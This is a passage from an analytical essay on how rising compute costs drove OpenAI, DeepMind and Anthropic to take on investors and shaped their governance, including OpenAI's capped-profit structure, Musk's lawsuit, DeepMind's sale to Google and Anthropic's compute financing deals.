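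The founders came closest to agreeing on a for-profit company with Musk. On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at the two-player version of Dota, and that evening Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. Six weeks of negotiation followed. Musk wanted 50–60% of the equity, according to his go-between Shivon Zilis. He also wanted to control the board at the start and to be chief executive. He had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose.

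On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they could not accept the plan. They wrote that the structure would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over, and that he would not fund OpenAI again until they had firmly committed to stay. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. The plan failed over who would control OpenAI, although the negotiators had all accepted that it could have a for-profit arm.

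Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla. By OpenAI's account, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, rising exponentially. This would have solved the money problem for several years, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever worried about having no strategy independent of Tesla. In his journal, Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something new third. He added that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

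OpenAI also considered an initial coin offering, in which it would have sold digital tokens to the public through a for-profit subsidiary to raise $10 billion. According to OpenAI, Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018 and told the others they had solved the funding problem. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support it, because it would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. By then the others had lost enthusiasm too. Musk left in February, convinced that only Tesla could raise enough to compete with Google.

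Altman was already working on another plan, to take money from private investors but limit what they could earn. Unlike the other options, it would let many investors contribute without any of them gaining control, and it would keep a nonprofit in charge. Keeping the nonprofit in charge mattered a lot to Brockman, who had told Musk in January that OpenAI's biggest asset was the moral high ground and that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

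The plan also dealt with staff pay, which was a problem because a nonprofit has no shares to offer. Brockman wrote in the same email that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. He wanted to grow from about 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

OpenAI announced the new company in *OpenAI LP* (March 2019). It said it had decided to scale up much faster than originally planned and would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers. No existing legal form seemed to fit, so it designed a "capped-profit" company.

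Each investor agreed with OpenAI in advance on a maximum return, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, as the risk to investors fell. Employees also received equity with capped returns.

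The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their money.

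Most investments never come near a return of 100 times, so a cap at that level matters only if a company becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI argued that AGI would make it that valuable, and expected that it would then create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

In 2019, OpenAI planned to focus only on developing new technology, with no commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return after it had built safe AGI. That was a lot to ask of investors who were expected to supply billions of dollars. OpenAI did not keep to this plan. It released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and running models for customers is now part of its $50 billion bill. Some of its staff had left to found Anthropic before ChatGPT's release.

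Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Altman said the money was cash, not credits for Microsoft's cloud service Azure, though Brockman said OpenAI would run its projects exclusively on Azure and the two companies would build supercomputers together. Vanian's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019), published at the time, takes its title from a remark by Altman.

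The partnership let OpenAI use hardware on a scale it could not afford to buy, which was much of what Sutskever had hoped to get from a chip start-up. The cluster that trained GPT-3 had twice as many chips as the one in his 2017 budget and would have cost about 20 times as much to buy.

Microsoft's reasons for paying were less obvious. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). He said OpenAI wanted very capital-intensive projects, such as giant data centres full of expensive computers. But Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, which a donor would not have cared about.

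### What the 2025 restructuring kept and dropped

In 2024 OpenAI planned another restructuring, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, the attorneys general of both states could object. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts. The revised restructuring took effect that October.

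The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

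| | OpenAI LP, 2019 | OpenAI Group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times the investment in the first round | Ordinary stock with no cap |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | 26% of the stock and a warrant |
| Control | The nonprofit's board controls the company | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Whose interests count | The mission comes before investors' returns | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions; in others, directors also weigh stakeholders' interests |
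| Conflicts of interest | Board members with stakes cannot vote on payouts and similar matters | Most directors must be independent, as the company's own board judges it |
| Outside checks | None in the announcement | Regular meetings with California's attorney general and 21 days' notice of major changes |

The Foundation's new stake is worth something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing in that case. In return, it gave up most of the gains from extraordinary success. The journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete illustrated this tradeoff with the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. On Korinek's assumptions, OpenAI might reach a value of $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that and Microsoft less than 1%. A 26% stake would be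 worth about $8 trillion, before any dilution or gain from the warrant. These figures are very speculative, but the founders had designed the caps for that kind of outcome.

The safety provisions are more specific than those OpenAI announced in 2019. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells itself or creates most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. However, these rights depend on a special class of stock, which the Foundation's board can give up if it warns California first.

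The Foundation's control is also weaker in practice than on paper, because at the start everyone except Kolter sat on both boards, though a second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. Page Hedley, a former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, told Obsolete that this overlap undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors. Another former employee, Todor Markov, thought the problem was partly remedied by the directors' legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

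The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had tried at least once, when it fired Altman as chief executive in 2023. That episode arguably supports Weissman's view, since Altman returned within days and two of the directors who had opposed him lost their seats.

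### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Just before the trial, four of his original 26 claims remained: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, 2026). The last was the claim that donors had given money for a charitable purpose and the founders had used it for something else. Musk asked the court to unwind the 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and award damages, which would go to charity, of up to $134 billion by one account and $150 billion by another.

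Before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce, and that he had in any case sued too late. In court, its lawyers added that his gifts had come without conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to keep up with Google, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

The most damaging evidence came from Brockman. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer confronted him with a line from his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The lawyer asked why he had not given most of the money to the nonprofit. TechCentral.ie reported that Brockman answered that he and his colleagues had created the best-funded nonprofit in history, with equity worth more than $150 billion.

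Sutskever and Altman both told the jury that the need for compute came before the discussion of a for-profit. Sutskever dated that discussion to the Dota victory and said that progress in AI requires "a big computer". Altman recalled that Musk responded to the same victory by saying that OpenAI needed far more capital.

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. It took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026; Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).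 No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to its donors or enriched themselves unjustly.

Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, no notice of appeal or ruling was publicly known.

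### Did cost force the change?

The emails strongly support part of OpenAI's account. Sutskever asked for money for GPUs one day before the founders began to discuss a new structure. Musk, who later opposed OpenAI in court, also thought it would need billions. He said so again in December 2018, after he had left and had no stake to negotiate. If the need for compute had been just an excuse, it is hard to see why he would have agreed with the other founders.

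But the founders made the change because of costs they forecast, not bills they were already struggling to pay. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever truly wanted a public benefit corporation, but he also wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018, three months before OpenAI LP was announced, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. He may have been counting money from investors in the new company, but OpenAI was not about to run out.

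By a rough estimate, donations might have paid for GPT-3 but not GPT-4. If GPT-3's compute, including experiments and failed runs, cost ten times the rental price of its final run, the total was about $50 million. A nonprofit that raised $135 million in all might just have managed that alongside its salaries. At ten times the amortised cost of its final run, GPT-4's compute would have cost $400 million, and the hardware cost about twice that to buy. A donor-funded OpenAI would probably have fallen behind between 2020 and 2022, or perhaps earlier, since Google could have hired away its researchers and a cloud company would have had less reason to build a special cluster for a charity.

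Sutskever's $10 billion forecast was far too low, but the error hardly affected OpenAI's choice to seek investors, because $10 billion was already about 75 times what donors ever gave. Knowing about the $50 billion bill for 2026 would have given him an even stronger reason to do so. The low forecast may have had more effect on the terms of the investment, because in 2019 OpenAI could still imagine raising a few billion dollars from patient, mission-minded investors and waiting for AGI before it sold anything.

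Musk's explanation has some support too. In the email that ended the 2017 negotiations, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. In the next sentence, they said they had failed to object sooner to Musk's demand for control because they thought their own equity was good enough. The prospect of money had made them too willing to accept his company, which they then turned down. So the email shows that they cared about getting rich, but not that this was why they first wanted a for-profit. Brockman's journal line about reaching $1 billion also supports Musk's explanation and is harder to dismiss.

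OpenAI needed outside capital to stay at the frontier, and its founders also stood to gain from a structure that could attract it. Cost can explain why OpenAI took on investors, but not why Brockman's share should be worth $30 billion, since giving a founder a larger stake does not raise money for GPUs. Apart from the cost of compute, OpenAI needed equity to hire staff. Musk himself had suggested an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit in November 2015, before anyone at OpenAI was worried about compute. He objected to paying staff a nonprofit salary plus stock in Y Combinator, which he said would confuse their incentives.

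O'Brien concluded after the trial that cost clearly limited OpenAI's options, but that the importance of profit as a motive remains in dispute. That seems right for 2019, but cost is a weaker explanation for the removal of the profit caps in 2025. When Altman announced that decision, he said that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies, and he did not mention compute.

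OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit's governance, according to Obsolete. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had promised $30 billion but could have cut this by a third if OpenAI kept its old structure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Even then, SoftBank was prepared to invest $20 billion. The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Obsolete also quotes, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment does not really hinder fundraising. His argument applies less well to later investors, who had lower caps. Still, investors would have had little reason to fight the caps unless they thought their returns might one day exceed them.

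OpenAI's need for capital has kept growing since it removed its profit caps. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expects to spend about as much on compute for research alone by 2028, according to The Paypers. A source told Reuters that the company was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030 (*OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). In June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Altman had said the previous autumn that going public was the most likely path because OpenAI needed so much capital, Fortune (2026) reported.

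## DeepMind: a lab that sold itself early to a rich owner

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg was already worried about the dangers, and in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong he called AI his "number one risk for this century". The lab, which later built AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, sold itself to Google in January 2014, almost two years before OpenAI was founded.

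If OpenAI changed its structure because its founders had underestimated the cost of AI, then a lab that secured its money early should have kept more of its independence. DeepMind is a good test of that idea because its founders sold the company when frontier training runs were still cheap and several buyers wanted it, and Google, which bought it, could pay for almost anything they had in mind.

### Why the founders sold, and on what terms

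Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, also tried to buy DeepMind, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. The review reports that Google paid $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million. Smith, writing for the technology site Sifted, gives the price as $400 million.

Hassabis said in *The Thinking Game*, a 2024 documentary about the lab, that DeepMind's investors had not wanted to sell and that the company would have sold for much more later. He said he sold anyway because it was best for the mission and there was no time to waste. He also stood to gain personally, though by his own account he could have made more by waiting.

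Compute can't have been an urgent problem in 2014, when even the largest training run probably cost less than $100,000. DeepMind's best-known work at the time of the sale was a program that learned to play Atari video games, and it ran on modest hardware. Researchers cost DeepMind far more than computing did, and it had to compete for them with Google and Facebook while selling almost nothing. The founders seem to have sold the company partly to pay people and partly because they expected to need much bigger computers, though it is less clear whether they foresaw how much bigger.

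The founders also asked for safeguards. DeepMind kept its headquarters in London, and the founders later said that Google had agreed to keep the lab's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the two sides had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, which gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

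On paper, that was a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's profit caps, because it directly addressed who would control AGI. But nobody outside the two companies could enforce it, and the people with the most reason to do so now worked for Google. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes an early meeting of a safety council, held at SpaceX in 2015. Musk concluded that the council was worthless, and he co-founded OpenAI that December, partly because he feared what Google would do with AGI.

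### What Google paid for

UK companies have to file accounts, so DeepMind's spending is public in a way that OpenAI's was not.

| Year | Revenue | Staff and related costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40 million | £105 million | Loss of £127 million before tax |
| 2017 | £54 million | £200 million | Loss of £302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | £398 million | Loss of £470 million |
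| 2019 | £266 million | £468 million | Loss of £477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | £473 million | Profit of £44 million |

In 2015, staff and related costs were only £44.2 million, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. They rose almost elevenfold by 2020, or about 1.6 times a year. That is fast for a payroll but well below the 2.4 times a year at which the cost of frontier training runs grew. By late 2020 DeepMind had around 1,000 staff, as The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported, so it was spending close to half a million pounds per person. (The category also includes travel, office equipment and software.)

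DeepMind spent most of its money on staff, who accounted for 60% of its £333.8 million ($433 million) in expenses in 2017, according to Business Insider. Its 2016 accounts include a £41.1 million service fee, which Quartz noted covered buildings as well as running computer systems, so computers made up at most a quarter of that year's expenses. Even at Google's public rental price, the final run for AlphaGo Zero would have cost $35 million, about 8% of DeepMind's 2017 expenses.

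No donor-funded lab could have matched DeepMind's spending. In 2017 alone, it spent more than three times what OpenAI's nonprofit ever received in donations.

Google covered the gap between DeepMind's revenue and costs. DeepMind lost about £1.4 billion from 2016 to 2019. At the end of 2018 it owed £1.04 billion, due within a year (Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*). Google then waived a £1.1 billion loan, and DeepMind's parent agreed to keep funding it for at least another year (Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*).

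DeepMind's profit in 2020 does not mean that it had begun to support itself. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported that revenue had more than tripled in a year, that DeepMind gave no specific reason, and that some people suspected creative accounting. (ITPro assigns the £473 million staff bill to 2019, but The Standard gives £468 million for that year, so the larger figure almost certainly belongs to 2020.) In 2016 all of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. If that was still largely true in 2020, Alphabet could have made DeepMind profitable by paying it more for the same research.

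DeepMind also depended on Google for chips. In his July 2017 email asking for 5,000 GPUs, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's lab had 15,000–20,000. He wrote that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. He added that when people at Brain ran neural networks, "it eats up everyone's quotas at DeepMind".

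Sutskever had worked at Google Brain until the end of 2015, so he was better informed than most outsiders, but he introduced the remark about quotas with "apparently" and was probably repeating what he had heard. If he was right, DeepMind had to compete with Google's other projects for computing power. It was still in a comfortable position, because it could borrow as many GPUs for one project as Sutskever hoped OpenAI would own in total.

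Five thousand GPUs would have cost about $14 million at the price he expected to pay, roughly a thirtieth of DeepMind's expenses for 2017. The lab could have bought its own hardware that year if its owner had given it the cash, but it still depended on the owner because it had no other way to pay its staff.

### The talks on independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to loosen Google's control. In May 2021 the journalist Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. According to The Verge's summary, the founders had suggested, among other things, giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) notes that a partial spin-out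 was another option. Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* describes plans for a "global interest company", which would have served the public as well as its investors.

Like the capped-profit company that OpenAI set up in 2019, these proposals were meant to give the founders commercial money without full commercial control. But OpenAI's nonprofit created its company itself and could set the terms before investors arrived. DeepMind's founders had already sold their company, so they needed Google to give up some of its control.

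They would also have needed to replace Google's money. DeepMind's revenue and profit for 2020 imply costs of about £780 million, or roughly $1 billion. To keep a fully independent DeepMind at the same size, outside investors would have had to put in as much every year as Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2019. Google could have kept paying part of this in a partial spin-out, but it would then have kept a strong say in what the lab did.

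Computing power, as well as money, tied the lab to Google. In its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, DeepMind reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, including heating, which averages about 840 kilowatts. The 10,000 chips that trained GPT-3 would draw about 3,000 kilowatts at full power, not counting the rest of their servers. DeepMind's figure covers only operations under the UK company's control, so the computers that train its models must be elsewhere in Google. If the same was true in 2021, an independent DeepMind would have had to rent Google's data centres or build its own.

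Google had little reason to agree. It had paid DeepMind's losses for seven years, and in late 2020 AlphaFold, the lab's program for predicting protein shapes, had shown how valuable its research could be. The founders could have sold to another buyer in 2014, but by 2021 their only real threat was to resign.

According to Singh, after the talks ended, a board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The agreement Hodson described called for an ethics board to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, which a board composed mainly of Google executives could hardly do.

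### The merger with Google Brain and what came after

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis became head of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI work, became chief scientist. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress", as The Verge's *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* reported.

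Pichai's stated reason was speed, but cost probably mattered as well. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. A company with two labs that each wanted to train such a model would have to buy twice as much hardware or make the labs take turns. By Sutskever's account, Google's two labs had been getting in each other's way since at least 2017.

The directors of the UK company wrote in the 2024 accounts that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". That may be accurate for the legal entity, which kept selling research to the rest of Alphabet, but the entity seems to have had little independence left. Neither of its two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, was a founder. Other Alphabet companies employed its entire workforce, and DeepMind relied on a written promise from Google to keep funding it for at least 12 months. Large groups often run their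 subsidiaries this way, so this does not prove that the lab's scientists had no say over safety. But any say they had depended on Google's management, which they had no legal right to overrule.

For three years, Hassabis's position in the company was probably the most important safeguard. He could delay a model or assign people to safety research because Pichai had put him in charge. He gave up that position in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff about the changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. According to Jungco (2026), in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*, Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, and Dean left. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) linked the change to pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Pro, a new version of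 Google's main model, was months late, and several top researchers had left for competitors.

Later that month, Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). These employees probably know the team better than outsiders do, and lobbyists have their own reasons to play down risks, although a team outside the lab might find it easier to criticise the lab's models.

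### Did seeing the cost early help?

DeepMind's founders recognised before most people that they would need a rich backer, but they still lost the argument over control. So forecast error alone cannot explain why other labs lost their independence. A lab that expects large bills still has to find someone to pay them, and a backer who pays for everything can usually refuse to give up control. OpenAI's founders would have faced the same problem even if they had forecast the $50 billion bill for 2026 perfectly.

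A more accurate cost forecast might not have won DeepMind's founders a better deal in 2014. They may have foreseen that costs would rise, but not how far. Had they expected to need $1 billion a year by 2020, they might have held out for a long funding commitment or for shares that carried a veto, since they had other bidders. But Google would also have known how much it was giving away, and it might have offered less or withdrawn.

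The legal terms seem to matter more than the forecast. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and two attorneys general could press it to keep that right in 2025. DeepMind had a private agreement with Google, so no public official had a duty to intervene when Google lost interest in sharing control.

A good argument for the founders' decision is that the sale gave them about nine years of research freedom. Smith describes a lab that did blue-sky research with Google's money and hardware and ran largely independently until the AI boom. DeepMind worked on Go, protein folding and safety without having to sell products to the public. AlphaFold won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. OpenAI, which had also hoped to avoid commercial products, released ChatGPT less than four years after it took on investors.

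Rivals envied DeepMind's position. In October 2020, more than a year after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Altman wrote that the lab could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" unless it had many billions to spend. The message is listed by Internal Tech Emails, a website that publishes documents from court cases.

The reply is right about research, but the founders also wanted a say in who would control AGI, and the sale did not secure that. Google let them choose their projects while it could wait for results. Once ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, the company wanted products from the same researchers. It is hard to say whether the founders could have done better by waiting. A later sale might have brought a higher price and firmer terms, but until then they would have needed several hundred million dollars a year to stop Google from hiring their staff.

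## Anthropic: a safety company that had to pay for frontier models

Anthropic's seven co-founders knew more about the cost of frontier AI than the founders of OpenAI or DeepMind had. They left OpenAI, where several of them had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3, around the end of 2020. They expected training to become much more expensive, so they set up a public benefit corporation and never tried to fund it with donations. If bad forecasts were the main reason safety-oriented labs made concessions for money, Anthropic should have made the fewest.

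### Why a safety group would train frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' reasons. They thought that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade if compute kept growing, and that nobody knew how to make such a system reliably behave well.

Anthropic's founders concluded that safety research needs frontier models, for four reasons. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Researchers can test some safety methods only on capable models. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, because they want it to work on later models. And the founders thought that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models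 could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

Anthropic's founders knew that a safety lab building frontier models might speed up the technology they worried about. But they thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with models far behind the frontier. At first they leaned towards caution. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for research, and began to release it only when other companies' public models had nearly caught up.

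The four reasons are good reasons to study frontier models but weaker reasons to train them, since researchers could in principle study another company's models. But companies rarely gave outsiders the parameters of their best models or let them change how those models were trained, and much of Anthropic's research needs both.

The argument also doesn't show how close to the frontier a safety lab has to be. If the cost of a frontier run grows 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, a lab that spends what the leaders spent a year ago pays 29–42% as much as they do now. With a two-year lag, it pays 8–17%. Such a lab would miss problems that were new that year, but it could still test Constitutional AI and most other methods.

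A lab that funds its research by selling models cannot accept that lag, because customers can soon get last year's abilities almost free. Anthropic's business therefore needed models at the frontier, which cost much more than the near-frontier models its research needed.

### From $124 million to nearly $10 billion a quarter

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, in May 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded AI safety work for years. That was almost as much as donors ever gave OpenAI's nonprofit. The investors received equity, but many shared the founders' worries, so Anthropic gave up little by taking their money. A second round in 2022 brought in $580 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

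In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. Anthropic wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months. The training run would take about 10^25 FLOP, roughly 30 times as much as GPT-3. The amortised cost of that run would have been only about $20 million, based on estimates for GPT-4. Anthropic was budgeting for a whole lab, and seems to have understood that the final training run would be a small part of the total cost.

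The budget was about the right size. The plan implied total spending of about $670 million a year, and Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. The concession was in the pitch's argument. A month earlier, in "Core views on AI safety", Anthropic had warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy AI. In the pitch, it used such a race as a reason to invest, telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

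Cloud companies supplied most of the next few billion dollars. Google bought a stake in early 2023 and promised up to $2 billion more that October. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. In return, Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's own chips. Much of the money would therefore return to the investors as payment for compute.

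These investors also compete with Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists the risks that Anthropic described to prospective shareholders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all both investors in Anthropic and its customers, need compute for their own AI products and could serve themselves first. They might also learn from Anthropic's orders how its business works and use that against it. Since May 2026, Anthropic has also rented compute from SpaceX, which now owns the maker of Grok.

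Outsiders can't easily follow these relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen ties to suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named the tie in only four cases. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

In July 2025 Amodei told staff, in a memo obtained by Wired, that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and called that a real downside, but wrote that keeping bad people from ever benefiting was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He said the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.

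Amodei tried to limit the concession to a purely financial stake. He still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, since a government that hosts the chips could seize or use them. He admitted that a potential investor in the next round has some soft power even without a vote. Qatar's sovereign fund joined a $13 billion round two months later. The memo is unusually direct evidence that cost changed a decision, because Amodei named the principle he was relaxing and gave the need for capital as his reason.

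By then Anthropic's sales were growing faster than its bills. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later they cost 55% of revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion for the half-year. That makes about $9 billion, of which $5.6 billion fell in the second quarter, by Forlini's account. (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than that total and may include other research costs.)

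Anthropic's compute bill rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, its annual spending is about 90 times what it was in 2023, having grown more than fourfold a year. The $124 million from its first funding round would now cover a little over a day of compute.

The founders had expected training to be expensive, but they had not foreseen how many people would want to use the models. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how the company scrambled to find capacity after unexpected demand for the coding tool Claude Code and a related product, Cowork. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute it had booked at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

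Anthropic blamed that spending, together with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, for its operating loss of $567 million. Without the charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the business could cover its expensive compute. Anthropic had learned that waiting to buy compute was costly, and it signed contracts for many years ahead.

### How suppliers finance their own customer

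Some of those contracts come with loans from the seller. The largest is with Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026 and works as follows:

1. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter.
2. Anthropic can pay the fee with a note, which is a written promise to pay later. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of these notes, and never hands over any cash.
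3. Each note carries interest at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a breach period.
4. Every quarter, the interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic pays interest on the interest.

If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% interest compounded quarterly, or about $1.90 billion at 13%. If it used the whole $42 billion, a full year's interest at 9% would add about $3.9 billion.

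Broadcom gets a customer that orders chips in numbers few other companies could, and Anthropic gets to use the chips before it has earned the money to pay for them. But Broadcom now depends on Anthropic's future sales as both its lessor and its lender, and Anthropic owes more each quarter it postpones payment.

Google and Amazon give Anthropic money in exchange for notes or shares when it reaches agreed milestones. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's milestones depend on how much computing capacity is in place. The targets are not shown in the public contracts. Forlini gives lower figures for the potential financing, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, perhaps because Anthropic had already received part of the money.

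Revenue targets matter more for a safety company than a high interest rate does. Anthropic can repay a loan with money from any source, including new investors. But to receive funding that depends on revenue, it has to sell more, and delaying a model could cause it to miss a target. Nobody outside the two companies can judge how hard the targets are to meet.

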